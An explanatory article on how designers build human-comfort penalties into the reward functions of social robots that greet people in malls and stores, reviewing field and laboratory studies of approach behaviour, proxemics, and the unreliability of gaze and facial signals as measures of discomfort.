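# Writing human comfort into the reward functions of robots that approach people in public

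## Robots that speak first, and what a reward function is

Social robots interact with people through speech, gesture and gaze, and some of them speak first. These robots greet strangers in malls, station halls and office lobbies, offer handshakes or join groups that are already talking. Many follow a fixed script. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives a number after each one and gradually comes to favour actions that bring higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that determines those numbers. Engineers who want such a robot to be considerate have to build that into the reward function, usually as a discomfort penalty, which lowers the number when a person appears uneasy, startled or bothered.

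In October 2026 a Chinese company was bringing 100 humanoid robots to 100 cookware stores to greet shoppers and recommend pots and pans, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots as your new cookware shopping buddy* (2026). The ten store managers interviewed for *How would store managers employ social robots?* gave two main reasons for wanting a robot that attracts passersby: it is cheap labour, and it offers something human staff cannot. But a greeting also reaches people who were on their way somewhere else, and a sudden one can startle them. In *Can User-Centered Reinforcement Learning Allow a Robot to Attract Passersby*, Ozaki, Ishihara and colleagues (2019) describe the robot's dilemma as whether to act for its owner's benefit or the passerby's comfort, since the two may call for different behaviour.

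Even the benefit to the owner is uncertain. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *From Metrics to Meaning*, put a 28 cm talking robot at the entrance of a Japanese bedding store on some days and left the entrance without one on others. The share of passersby who stopped rose from 0.73% to 1.50% with the robot, which a reward function based on stops would have scored as a clear success. But the share who bought something barely changed, at 17 of 20,180 passersby on the days without the robot and 18 of 21,938 on the days with it. These counts are small enough that they could hide a modest gain or loss, but interviews with the staff suggest why the extra stops did not become sales. Many of the additional people who stopped were children, who, one clerk said, "don't buy beds", and the clerks held back to avoid interrupting the robot.

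A robot that waits until someone addresses it has an easier task than one that speaks first, because the person who walks up has already shown an interest and also picks the distance. Waiting doesn't necessarily attract less attention. *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with more than 65,000 pedestrians that compared a robot that raised its hand and called out a greeting with one that muttered about being in trouble until somebody spoke to it. The greeting stopped 5.7% of pedestrians and the muttering stopped 10.6%.

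The other task is moving past people without touching or crowding them, which roboticists call socially aware navigation. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveys more than a hundred learning systems for it. In this task the robot is trying to reach a destination, and it can succeed without a stranger ever noticing it. A robot that speaks first needs the stranger's attention, and getting that attention may disturb them. Before any engagement (the interaction between a person and a robot, from first contact to parting) has begun, the robot also has to decide whether to speak, and at that point it has the least information about the person.

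### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the robot is in a state, which describes the situation as well as its sensors and software can, such as nobody there, someone walking by or someone looking over. The robot takes an action, such as waiting, blinking its lights or greeting. The situation changes, the reward function returns a number, and the next step begins. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

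A greeting may lead to a reward only after the person has stopped, listened and asked for a demonstration, so adding up reward over time requires a convention for weighting later rewards. A discount factor, written γ and between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it is. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. At 0.999, which Ozaki and colleagues chose for a greeting robot in an office entrance, it counts for 99%.

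Their robot used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one entry, a Q-value, for every pair of state and action. The Q-value is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow from taking that action in that state and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each action the program corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

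Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ open to the robot there. The learning rate α sets how far the latest experience displaces the old estimate. Suppose the entry for greeting someone who is walking by stands at 1. The robot greets, the person hurries off, the reward is −3, and the best entry for the now empty lobby is 1. With γ = 0.999 and α = 0.5, again the settings of Ozaki and colleagues, the corrected entry is

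0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ −0.5.

A second encounter of the same kind would bring it down to about −1.25. If the entry for waiting in that state is higher, a robot that picks the highest entry will stay quiet the next time someone walks by. The change in behaviour comes entirely from the −3, which a person had to write.

To learn the value of a greeting in some state, the program has to try it there, including in states where its current estimate is poor. Researchers call this exploration. Trials in a simulator affect no one, but in a public place such as a lobby, the robot has to try its greetings on actual strangers.

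### Several aims in one number

The update formula accepts a single r. A designer with several aims therefore multiplies each of them by a weight and adds up the results. For a greeting robot the sum might look like this:

r = w₁ · (person uses the service) + w₂ · (person comes closer to using it) − w₃ · (sign of discomfort)

The weights determine how much each term counts relative to the others. If w₁ is 5 and w₃ is 1, five signs of discomfort offset the reward for one customer. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change the best policy, since only their ratios matter.

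Papers on crowd navigation provide compact examples of reward functions. The one in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) has three terms, each with its own weight: a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for colliding with a person, and a penalty that starts when the robot comes within a set "discomfort distance" of a person and grows as it gets closer. The reward function in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) has more terms. It rewards progress towards the goal, subtracts a constant amount at every time step, offsets part of that penalty when the robot moves fast, penalises intrusion into personal space (more heavily at speed), and has a separate term for yielding to a pedestrian who crosses the robot's path. Some of these terms conflict. The penalty per time step discourages standing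 still, which giving way often requires, so a designer who wants a robot to give way may have to reward that separately.

### Signals in place of feelings

No sensor can measure discomfort directly, so the third term of the greeting robot's reward function uses a discomfort signal. This is something measurable that stands in for the feeling, such as a step back, an averted gaze, a short distance or a person walking on. Ozaki and colleagues used a depth camera and tracking software to get a passerby's position and head angle. In place of discomfort, they counted unwanted calls, which were greetings to people who did not go on to use the service.

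Psychology gives some support for such substitutions. *Come Closer* (Moujahid, Robb and colleagues, 2023) draws on Michael Argyle's intimacy equilibrium model, according to which people respond to an invasion of their space by reducing eye contact or moving backwards. But a robot has to infer the invasion from the averted gaze, and people look away for many other reasons, such as checking a phone or hearing a friend call.

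Looking towards the robot is just as ambiguous. Most of the passersby who noticed the street robot in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) stared at it and turned their heads to keep it in sight, without slowing down. A reward function that treated a look as a sign of willingness would have rewarded the robot even when people had no intention of stopping. *NarraGuide* (2025), a study of a mobile robot in a museum, describes two children who hid behind their guardian in fright, watched the robot for a while and then ran away from it calling "Hi robot". Software could classify that episode as fear, curiosity or a friendly goodbye, depending on when it took its measurement.

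In *S.E.A.G.R*, Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026) designed a greeting robot that makes smaller gestures when a classifier labels a face as stressed. They acknowledge that the system cannot reliably tell a distressed person from someone whose resting expression looks tense, and they have not yet tested it with users.

Distance has an advantage over all of these because an inexpensive sensor can measure it directly. The distances designers use are usually based on the work of Edward T. Hall, the anthropologist who coined the word proxemics in 1963 for the study of how people use the space between them. Hall distinguished four zones around a person. In robotics, the intimate zone usually extends to 0.45 m, the personal zone (friends and family) to 1.2 m, and the social zone (acquaintances and formal business) to 3.6 m, with public space beyond.

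Hall's scheme describes distances between people, and it fits robots loosely. Moujahid and colleagues recorded 120 encounters over six weeks with a receptionist robot that could not move, so the visitors alone determined the distance. Those who talked to it came to between 0.41 and 1.47 m at their closest, mostly nearer than the social zone expected between strangers at a desk. Across all visitors, the closest approach averaged 0.99 m when the robot spoke in a low, soft, slow voice with reserved wording, and 1.36 m when its voice was higher, louder and faster and its wording more effusive.

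*A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites an experiment in which 60% of participants were comfortable at ordinary social distances from a robot, while 40% came so close that a human stranger might have felt threatened. In the earlier trials behind *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), most people were in Hall's personal zone, and the paper's table of zones applies only to Northern Europeans. Reviews cited in *SensHRPS* (2025), which investigates eye-tracking as a way to sense whether a robot's distance is comfortable, report that people often need more room around taller and more human-like robots.

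Borrowed distances can also change when designers apply them. Hussain and colleagues let their robot greet people who are between 0.5 and 2.5 m away and call this range consistent with Hall's social zone, although the part from 0.5 to 1.2 m falls in the personal zone. Distance also doesn't capture how the robot approached. *Exploring Non Verbal Strategies for Initiating an HRI* summarises research indicating that a fast approach can cause fear, while a very slow one can leave people unsure whether the robot is approaching to interact. A designer who relies on distance alone would score both approaches the same if they ended at the same spot.

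The substitution can carry over from training into testing. Kabir and Mysorewala include how often and how closely a robot comes near people in their list of quantitative comfort measures for navigation. A robot can therefore get a good comfort score without anyone asking people how they felt.

### When a greeting pays

Take the smallest version of the problem. One person walks by, and the robot either greets or stays silent. A greeting earns b points if the person wants the service and costs c points if not. Silence earns 0. If p is the chance that the person is willing, a greeting is worth p · b − (1 − p) · c on average, and that is above zero only when

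p > c / (b + c).

With b = 5, the threshold is 0.17 for c = 1, 0.5 for c = 5 and 0.8 for c = 20. At c = 1, the robot should speak to anyone with better than a one-in-six chance of being interested. At c = 20, it should ignore some people who would probably have said yes. Someone has to choose the discomfort penalty, and that choice changes whom the robot speaks to even if the sensors and the crowd stay the same.

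A learning robot can apply the threshold without calculating either it or p. In this one-step problem, the robot's Q-value for greeting fluctuates around p · b − (1 − p) · c in each state it can distinguish, and its policy is to greet whenever that Q-value exceeds the value of silence. The learning rate determines how widely the Q-value fluctuates. At α = 0.5, the most recent passerby's reaction accounts for half of the estimate, so one rude or delighted stranger can change the decision.

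Field trials give a rough idea of how low p is when a robot does not select whom it addresses. A robot that greets everyone breaks even when c equals b · p / (1 − p), and the answer depends heavily on which event the designer counts as success:

| Event that earns b = 5 | Share of passersby | Highest c at which greeting everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the greeting robot in the mall (Okafuji and colleagues) | 5.7% | 0.30 |
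| Hearing the mall robot's message to the end (Okafuji and colleagues) | 1.6% | 0.08 |
| Buying something at the bedding store with the robot outside (Song and colleagues) | 0.082% | 0.004 |

In the first row, one success offsets about 17 unwanted greetings, and in the last, about 1,200. A sale is worth more to a shop than a stop, so a sensible designer would also raise b, but that adds another number to choose. At c = 5, the robot should address only people whose chance of being willing is at least about nine times the mall's stopping rate. It can identify them only by ambiguous signals such as a slowing step or a turned head.

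Scoring silence as zero is also a simplification. At the bedding store, 0.73% of passersby stopped when there was no robot, about half the rate with one. A greeting adds little for someone who would have stopped anyway, so b overstates the gain from speaking, and the true threshold is higher.

The two-legged robot in *EmoBipedNav* (2025) adjusts its distance from pedestrians according to their emotions, and its reward function subtracts 0.1 when the robot enters someone's discomfort zone. With larger penalties, such as 0.6, the robot intruded less often but took longer to reach its goal. The terms of the reward function affect one another, so the team could not easily find the best combination of weights. They tuned the weights by trial and settled on a set they describe as suboptimal.

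## A robot that approached shoppers in a mall, and what field studies give designers

To choose a penalty for bothering a shopper, a designer first needs to know what happens when a robot approaches one. Much of that knowledge comes from field studies of robots that did not learn. In *How to Approach Humans?* (2010, first presented in 2009), Satake, Kanda and colleagues began with a robot in a shopping mall that followed a crude rule of going to the nearest person and speaking. They categorized its failures and then wrote better rules by hand.

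Some people were unreachable because they walked past before the robot could get to them. Others were unaware of the robot, even when it spoke to them. Others showed interest but were unsure whether the robot was trying to start a conversation, so they didn't talk to it. The rest understood that the robot was approaching them and rejected it.

All four failures can end with a person walking away, which a simple discomfort signal would detect. But only one of them, rejection, means that the person turned the robot down. An unaware person may have felt nothing, and an unsure one might have been glad to talk.

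### Choosing a person and getting there

The improved robot predicted where the people around it were about to walk and used the predictions to pick a target while that person was still some way off, in what Hall called public distance. It favored people who were strolling rather than those who seemed busy. It also looked for someone it could approach from the front, because people often fail to notice a robot that comes from the side or from behind.

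The planner made this choice by multiplying probabilities. In outline, the score for each candidate was

P(the robot can meet the person from the front) × P(the person is not in a hurry),

and the robot set off towards the person with the highest score. Suppose a shopper rushing by has values of 0.9 and 0.1, and a stroller further away has 0.3 and 0.6. The products are 0.09 and 0.18, so the robot goes to the stroller. If the planner had added the two numbers, as a reward function adds its terms, the scores would have been 1.0 and 0.9, and the robot would have gone after the rushing shopper. In a product, a very low value for one factor can't be made up by a high value for the other.

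Once the robot came within social distance, it watched how the person reacted and turned its body to face them, to show it was addressing them in particular. It began to talk if the person stopped, and gave up if they moved off.

### What the trial measured

Satake and colleagues compared the two versions in the mall. An approach succeeded if the person stopped to listen.

| | Simple robot | Improved robot |
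|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 57 | 59 |
| Failed because the person was unreachable, unaware or unsure | 29 (51%) | 14 (24%) |
| Rejected, out of those who understood the approach | 8 of 28 (29%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Succeeded | 20 (35%) | 33 (56%) |

The counts in the second and third rows are calculated from the successes and the two rejection rates. *A Robot that Approaches Pedestrians* (2012), a later account of the system, gives the same success rates and calls the improvement significant.

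Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing failures that happened before people had a chance to decide. Among people who understood why the robot had approached them, about the same share declined as before. This is a little surprising, since the improved robot chose people who looked as if they had time. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points in either direction.

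The improved robot was also refused more often, in 12 of 59 approaches against 8 of 57, because more people understood that it was talking to them. The trial did not measure comfort, so it is unknown whether those 12 people minded, or whether the 33 who stopped were pleased, curious or just being polite.

### Turning failures into a reward function

A designer who wanted a robot to learn this behaviour could draw on the study when choosing states, actions and rewards. The failures suggest which states the robot should distinguish: a person out of reach, one who hasn't noticed it, one who has noticed but seems uncertain, one who is listening and one who is leaving. The repairs suggest actions, such as moving round to the front, turning to face someone, speaking and giving up. The outcomes suggest events to reward or penalise. Ozaki and colleagues later built the reward function of their greeting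 robot from similar materials, with seven passerby states. Their general formula subtracts points when a passerby moves into a less comfortable state, but the designer must decide how many.

Satake's trial can't supply that number either. Suppose a success earns 5 points, as in the earlier example, and a refusal loses c points. The two robots then break even at similar penalties, c = 13.75 for the improved robot and c = 12.5 for the simple one. Now suppose every failed approach loses c points, because the sensors can't distinguish a refusal from a failure to notice the robot. The break-even points fall to 6.3 for the improved robot and 2.7 for the simple one. At c = 10, the improved robot would gain about 0.8 points per approach under the first rule and lose 1.6 under the second. Even if shoppers behaved identically, a learning robot would keep approaching people under the first rule and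 stop altogether under the second.

The improved robot avoided people in a hurry, so its trial also provides little evidence about how they respond to a well-executed approach. A designer who used estimates from this trial as a learning robot's starting values would have to guess the values for states where people are in a hurry, or let the robot learn those values by bothering such people.

Rewards in the field can also be slow to arrive. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, 29 passersby stepped in to help the street robot over 15.5 hours, fewer than two an hour. A robot that learned only from such events would have very little data after a day, so rules and estimates from earlier studies are useful even when incomplete.

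### Politeness and its price

The simple robot in the mall spoke to whoever was nearest. In *May I help you?*, Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro (2015) studied how mall staff avoid doing that without just waiting for customers to speak. When a visitor started towards them, staff took a few steps to meet the visitor before either had spoken. When a visitor's intention was unclear, staff showed that they were available and waited for the visitor to act. Kato and colleagues programmed a robot to do the same and tested it in a mall, where it started conversations successfully and was less intrusive to pedestrians.

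For a reward function, the useful addition is the robot's option to signal that it is available. Without it, the robot can only greet or stay silent, so it has to guess whether to greet an uncertain visitor, and the penalty determines how often it takes that risk. Signalling lets it gather more information while imposing less on the visitor. The robot still needs to recognise intention from movement, and ATR's *Dataset*, published by the Japanese research institute that made the recordings, shows why this is difficult. The dataset contains 63 ten-second trajectories of people who intended to interact with the robot and 67 of people with some other clear intention. Some visitors set off in another direction before turning towards the robot, so a robot that judged their intention after two or three seconds would have been wrong.

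Handing out flyers involves a clear trade-off between success and disturbance. Shi (2017), in *Social robots that naturally initiate interaction with people*, first analysed 400 attempts by ten people handing out flyers in an Osaka mall. Givers who walked towards a pedestrian and extended an arm only when close succeeded 72% of the time, while those who stood still and held out the flyer early succeeded 21% of the time. Pedestrians who had just seen someone else accept a flyer took one 56% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the others.

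Shi then wrote a planner that scored each possible approach by its expected gain and its disturbance to other pedestrians, and chose the one with the best overall score. This score closely resembles a reward function with a discomfort penalty, but Shi wrote the whole decision rule and the robot did not learn from the results.

The numbers in the planner's score came from different sources. Shi used observed acceptance rates to set a bonus of 0.6 for reaching a second pedestrian who had seen the first accept a flyer. To estimate discomfort, the planner used a model in which people are less comfortable the closer others are to them, with two parameters from earlier work, 1017.76 and 1.180. The coefficient that set the trade-off between gain and discomfort was 10.5, and Shi's only justification is that it was chosen "empirically". The discomfort total left out the person the robot was approaching,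 who counted only as a possible gain even if they didn't want a flyer.

In the field trial, the approaching robot handed out 0.18 flyers per passing pedestrian, compared with 0.12 for a version that stood and waited and 0.10 for three human givers. Among pedestrians who had not seen anyone else take a flyer, 77% accepted one from the approaching robot and 51% from the waiting one. The trial compared the whole planner with the waiting robot, so it did not test whether 10.5 was a good value.

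Shi also interviewed 17 pedestrians, which is more than most such studies did, but 16 of them had accepted a flyer. Six of the 16 gave reasons to do with the robot itself, such as curiosity about how it would react, and that effect will probably wear off as robots become common. The robot had 27 refusals in all, but only one person who had refused was interviewed. That person explained that the flyer was a map of the mall, where they had worked for more than ten years. Someone who found the robot irritating would have been unlikely to appear in the interviews. Yet four of the ten store managers Shi spoke to, who might deploy such a robot, said it must avoid bothering visitors.

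### People who arrive together

Satake's and Shi's planners each chose one person to approach, although many people in a mall are with someone. In the mall trial by Okafuji and colleagues, groups of two or more accounted for over 60% of the stops and nearly 90% of the times someone heard the robot's message to the end.

Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues (2026), in *The Individual-Targeting Assumption*, reviewed 63 studies of robots that take the initiative around groups. In 38 of them, the robot treated each person as a separate target. Among the 24 studies in which a robot tried to enter a group from outside, the reviewers found none in which it first worked out whether the group as a whole was open to an approach.

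A person who turns away from the robot may have lost interest, or may be checking with a friend whether to stop. In one of the reviewed field studies, people sitting together exchanged glances before they turned to an approaching robotic trash can. A reward function that penalised averted gaze as a sign of discomfort would lower the robot's reward during those few seconds and could teach it to leave too early.

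In 18 of the studies, the review also found cases where a robot engaged one member of a group and others felt excluded or took less part. These companions often direct no signals at the robot, so a penalty calculated from the target's behaviour will miss them. Shi's planner, by contrast, counted everyone's discomfort except the target's.

A person standing in front of a robot may not be there for the robot. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), an account of a social robot in a church, describes visitors who stopped there to read the research team's information sign and then left. Others saw them, assumed they would have to wait, and stayed away from the robot. The researchers called some other visitors starers because they came up to the robot, looked at it while it tried to start a conversation, kept looking, and eventually walked off. A reward function based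 on distance and gaze would give a starer an excellent score until the person walked off.

### Which success to reward

Okafuji and colleagues also tested a third version of the robot, which danced and sang. It stopped 7.7% of pedestrians, more than the greeting robot and fewer than the one that muttered about being in trouble. But only 26% of those who stopped for the dance stayed for the whole message, compared with 34% for the greeting and 42% for the muttering. These shares leave out children on their own, whom the system could not detect properly. The dance and the greeting therefore delivered the message to the same proportion of passersby, 1.6%. Dancing would score higher than greeting under a reward for stops, but the same under a reward for completed messages.

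Even the ranking of behaviours by how many people stopped depended on the day. At weekends the muttering robot stopped 11.4% of pedestrians and the dancing robot 6.3%, but on weekdays the dancing robot stopped 10.9% and the muttering robot 9.3%. The team tested the behaviours on different dates, so different crowds may explain part of this. They also noticed that most of the robot's attempts failed with people in a hurry, which supports Satake's decision to look for people who were strolling.

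The muttering would score well under a reward function based on stops or completed messages, and a penalty for unwanted calls would rarely apply because the muttering addresses nobody in particular. The robot also pretends to be in distress, so people stop to help and hear an advertisement for a shop. Okafuji and colleagues compare this to crying wolf and expect that repeated exposure could reduce trust. Their trial could not test that, and they did not interview any pedestrians. A learning robot rewarded when someone heard the message would have no record of the same person ignoring it a week later.

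The bedding store trial by Song and colleagues is a more recent example of a success measure hiding a loss. The team also tested the robot on a purpose-built stand at the entrance, which raised the share of passersby who stopped to 2.48%, the highest of the three arrangements. Shoppers made 13 purchases on those days, slightly fewer than in either of the other arrangements, although a difference that small may be chance. Clerks approached 20% of the people who stopped when there was no robot, 13% when there was a robot without the stand, and 5% when the robot was on the stand.

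The mix of people who stopped also changed. Adults with no children made 76% of the stops on days without the robot and 25% on days with it. That share fell partly because more children stopped, but the number of stops by these adults also fell, from about 112 to 81, even though slightly more people walked past on the days with the robot. These adults were the customers most likely to buy a bed. The trial cannot establish whether the robot put them off, the children around it did, or the crowds were different on those days.

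## A robot that read discomfort from movement and gaze

Four years before Satake and colleagues first presented their mall robot, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues described a laboratory robot that changed its behaviour when the person in front of it seemed uneasy, in *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2005). They returned to the system in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (2008). They reasoned that two people in conversation adjust their distance and eye contact, mostly without noticing, so that neither feels uncomfortable. A robot could adjust too if it could detect the other person's discomfort.

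### Two signals and two weights

After each exchange with a person, the robot, a Robovie II, received a reward of

r = −0.2 × (distance the person moved, in mm) + 500 × (share of the time the person looked at the robot).

The robot receives the highest possible reward, 500 points, when a person stands still and looks at it throughout. A movement of 250 mm, roughly a short step, lowers the reward by 50 points, as does a drop of 10 percentage points in gaze. The robot therefore receives 300 points if the person moves half a metre and looks at it 80% of the time, or if the person stays put and looks at it 60% of the time.

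The first term, based on movement, penalizes discomfort. The second, based on gaze, rewards attention, and it works against discomfort only because the robot earns fewer points when someone looks away. As written, the formula also penalizes a step towards the robot as much as a step back. Since movement is a total while gaze is a share, a fidgety person lowers the robot's reward more in a long exchange than in a short one.

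The formula's two signals came from a 2003 analysis of people's body movements around a robot, and its weights came from a pre-study. This is better evidence than Shi gave for the coefficient in the flyer planner. But the pre-study could only establish how movement and gaze trade off in the group that took part, and the robot applied that single rate to everyone it met.

### Adjusting six settings at once

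The robot's policy consisted of six numbers. Three were the distances it kept during activities suited to Hall's intimate, personal and social zones. The other three were how much it met the person's gaze, how fast it moved, and the timing of its movements. A Q-table would have been a poor fit because even five possible values for each number give 15,625 combinations, and the robot could try very few of them in half an hour with one person.

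Mitsunaga and colleagues used a policy-gradient method instead, which starts from one combination and looks for small changes that raise the reward. In a common version, the program draws up several variants of the current settings. In each variant it nudges every setting up, nudges it down or leaves it alone, at random, and the robot then uses each variant in an exchange. For setting i, the program calculates

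gᵢ = (average reward when i was nudged up) − (average reward when i was nudged down).

The robot raises the setting a little if gᵢ is positive and lowers it if gᵢ is negative. If the exchanges went best with the setting left alone, the robot doesn't change it. It then creates new variants around the new settings.

Suppose the robot tries ten variants, and the three with a larger personal distance average 315 points while the three with a smaller one average 300. The program would move the robot further away. But if the person had glanced at the door for a tenth of the time during one of the three larger-distance exchanges, that average would have been about 17 points lower, and the robot would have moved closer. The other five settings vary at the same time, which adds more noise. The method relies on repetition to reduce the effect of this variation, so the same person has to stay for many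 exchanges.

Because passersby in a mall or lobby don't stay, the robot would have to pool the reactions of many strangers, and its settings would fit an average person rather than any particular one.

### What happened in the laboratory

Fifteen people each spent 30 minutes with the robot. Mitsunaga and colleagues excluded three and compared the robot's final settings for the other 12 with those people's stated preferences. The final social distance was close to the preference of 10 people, but the final motion speed was close to the preference of only five. Averaged over the group, there was no statistically significant change.

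The count for social distance is encouraging, but a robot that never learned could also do fairly well on it, because an ordinary conversational distance suits many people. The average result gives no reason to think that learning helped the group as a whole. However, the study had only 12 participants and could have missed a real improvement. Mitsunaga and colleagues call it a pilot study in the 2008 abstract.

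The three exclusions are more informative than the averages. These people neither looked away nor moved, although their words and facial expressions showed discomfort. The formula gives the robot close to the maximum reward when someone stands rigid and keeps looking, so the robot could gain almost nothing by changing its behavior. Both abstracts report twelve subjects, leaving out these three. If they are counted as failures, which seems fair for a method meant to detect discomfort, the robot succeeded with 10 of 15 people on social distance and 5 of 15 on motion speed.

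Another participant stared harder at the robot when it moved too fast. A rise in gaze from 70% to 90% would add 100 points to the reward, and the person would have had to move half a metre to cancel that gain. The robot therefore received a higher reward for the behaviour that bothered this person. Longer training would have made the result worse, because the method was correctly increasing the reward.

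Mitsunaga and colleagues concluded that people who react differently need different reward functions. That seems right, but it is circular for a robot that uses a person's stare to measure comfort, because the robot must first determine whether the stare means interest or alarm to choose the correct reward function. It needs another source of information, such as a question, a second sensor or an earlier meeting.

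### Faces as a source of reward

The three excluded people did show discomfort in their faces, so a camera that recognised expressions might have detected it. Several later robots learned from faces, though mostly from signs of approval. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) classes the reward used by Mitsunaga and colleagues as implicit feedback, meaning the robot learns from people's spontaneous reactions rather than from ratings they enter. The same category includes a Nao robot that learned from a human teacher's facial expressions, a Reeti that learned from laughter and smiles, and a Tega whose reward was a weighted sum of engagement and how positive a face looked.

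*Trust Learning for Initiating Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Park and Park (2020), used facial expressions to address how a robot should approach someone. They wanted the humanoid robot Pepper to come within 50 cm of a person to take their temperature. Users watched a simulated Pepper move around a model of a person on a computer while a webcam recorded their faces. At every step, the user could click a button to say whether Pepper could come closer.

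Software extracted features from the face, and these became part of the state, together with Pepper's distance readings. They were not part of the reward. With d as the distance to the person and 0.5 m as the target, the reward was:

- 10 × (0.5 − d) at each step
- 30 × (the distance just closed), if the user had allowed Pepper to approach
- 300 for reaching the target
- −30 if the person moved out of detection range or the episode ran past 1,000 steps.

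This reward function has no penalty for a worried face. Pepper could learn that such a face tends to precede a refusal, but the function also handles refusals badly. With distances in metres, a robot waiting without permission loses 15 points per step at 2 m but only 5 at 1 m. Pepper therefore scores better by coming closer after a refusal, as long as the person doesn't back off. If it drives the person out of range, it loses only 30 points, the same as for two steps of waiting at 2 m.

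Park and Park report that the reward climbed for about 300 episodes and then settled near 300, the bonus for success, so Pepper was usually reaching its target. They say the trained robot moves in a way that lowers discomfort. But they assumed that the face shows how the user feels about the approach, and the rising reward does not test that assumption. A user watching a figure on a screen also has much less reason to be uneasy than a person with a robot half a metre away.

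A robot waiter provides a better test because it learned from people in the same room. In *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, 21 people played customers while the robot learned how to approach and where to stand. One version based its reward on an estimate of the customer's facial expression, and another on what the customer said. Participants found both versions more enjoyable and sociable, and their positioning more appropriate, than a robot that had stopped learning or one that behaved at random. This is evidence that a facial reward can improve an approach even when the readings are imperfect.

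But Gunes and Churamani (2023), who worked on the waiter, report in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that customers preferred the version that listened to them. They conclude that a robot with a task to do can't adapt well from emotion alone. The design of the comparison probably explains part of the preference, since people rated the spoken version especially highly for understanding and adapting to what they said, and only that version used their words. A greeting robot would rarely have this option, because few people who walk past a robot stop to tell it that it came too close. Gunes and Churamani also note that deliberate feedback tends towards praise and becomes less frequent as people tire of giving it.

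They are sceptical of the emotion-recognition software that researchers usually install on robots. Developers train much of it on still pictures from the internet, cropped to the face and labelled with one of six basic emotions. Most of the faces belong to young and middle-aged adults. When Gunes and colleagues ran such models on recordings of people doing work-like tasks, the models sometimes labelled concentration as "surprise" or a negative emotion.

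A system can also miss a signal because its designers chose the wrong place to look for it. In an earlier experiment that Gunes and Churamani recount, 30 people played a memory game while sensors recorded their heart activity and the muscles of the arm they played with. At the hardest level, the players' tension showed clearly in their other hand, which rested in their lap without a sensor. Better software could not have recovered the missing data. Mitsunaga's robot similarly missed discomfort that people showed in their words and faces.

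### How well the signals match what people report

Researchers sometimes provoke discomfort to get examples of it. In *Comfortability Analysis Under a Human–Robot Interaction Perspective* (2023), the humanoid robot iCub interviewed 29 researchers for a magazine column and complimented, ignored, interrupted and insulted them. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared facial expressions with questionnaire answers in *Alleviating Interview Stress*. They put 28 students through a mock job interview with a Nao robot that was either encouraging or harsh, and that either nodded and looked at them while they spoke or stayed in an idle posture.

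Changes in fearful expression correlated only weakly with the anxiety students reported (r = 0.26), and changes in negative expression overall had practically no correlation with it (r = 0.005). The sample was small, so the true correlation for fear could still be moderate. But for 32% of the students, expression and reported anxiety changed in opposite directions, and a robot that inferred anxiety from these faces would have been wrong about them.

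Students whose interviewer nodded and looked at them showed a larger increase in fearful and sad expressions than the others, but reported no significant difference on any questionnaire measure. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that nodding made faces more expressive, rather than simply reducing anxiety. The harsh interviewer, by contrast, got a discomfort rating of 4.6 out of 7, twice that of the encouraging one. A reward function that subtracted points for fearful and sad faces would have taught the robot to stop nodding, even though nodding had no significant effect on the students' questionnaire answers.

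Concentration causes a similar error in older people. Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, filmed 35 people aged 70 or over answering questions from a small humanoid robot and from a human. In eight of the 33 usable recordings with the robot, software labelled the face as sad or disgusted at least a quarter of the time. The team watched the videos and saw that these labels often appeared when someone was trying to understand a question or think of an answer, and attributed the labels to lowered eyebrows. People also have to work out what a greeting robot is saying, often in a noisy place, so the robot could lose points whenever someone tried hard to listen.

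Yamamoto and colleagues trusted smiles more. About as many participants smiled at the start with the robot (21) as with the human (22), and the team took this as a sign that people accepted the robot as a conversation partner. That may be true, but people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment, and few of these participants said they wanted the robot's attention.

Sometimes the camera can't get a usable picture. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) used two cameras to record people's emotions as a humanoid guided them on a walk, but had to discard the data because the lighting varied, the cameras were too far away and the participants looked down as they walked. Other software didn't help. A station hall would present all three problems, and people there would be in more of a hurry.

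Eye-tracking avoids some of these difficulties by putting the camera on the person. In *SensHRPS*, 19 people wearing eye-tracking glasses sat and chatted with Ameca, a 187 cm humanoid, at four distances from 2 m down to 0.5 m. Average comfort fell only from 8.3 to 7.6 out of 10, so there was little discomfort to detect. The best program, a decision tree that relied mainly on the smallest pupil diameter, classified 67% of the recordings correctly as comfortable or not.

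A Transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, had done much better in an earlier study of conversations between humans. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.87 in that study and 0.57 with Ameca. The two studies drew the line between comfort and discomfort at different ratings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the most useful signal also changed, from gaze patterns in human conversation to pupil size with the robot, which suggests that discomfort signals from human conversation need to be tested again before robots use them.

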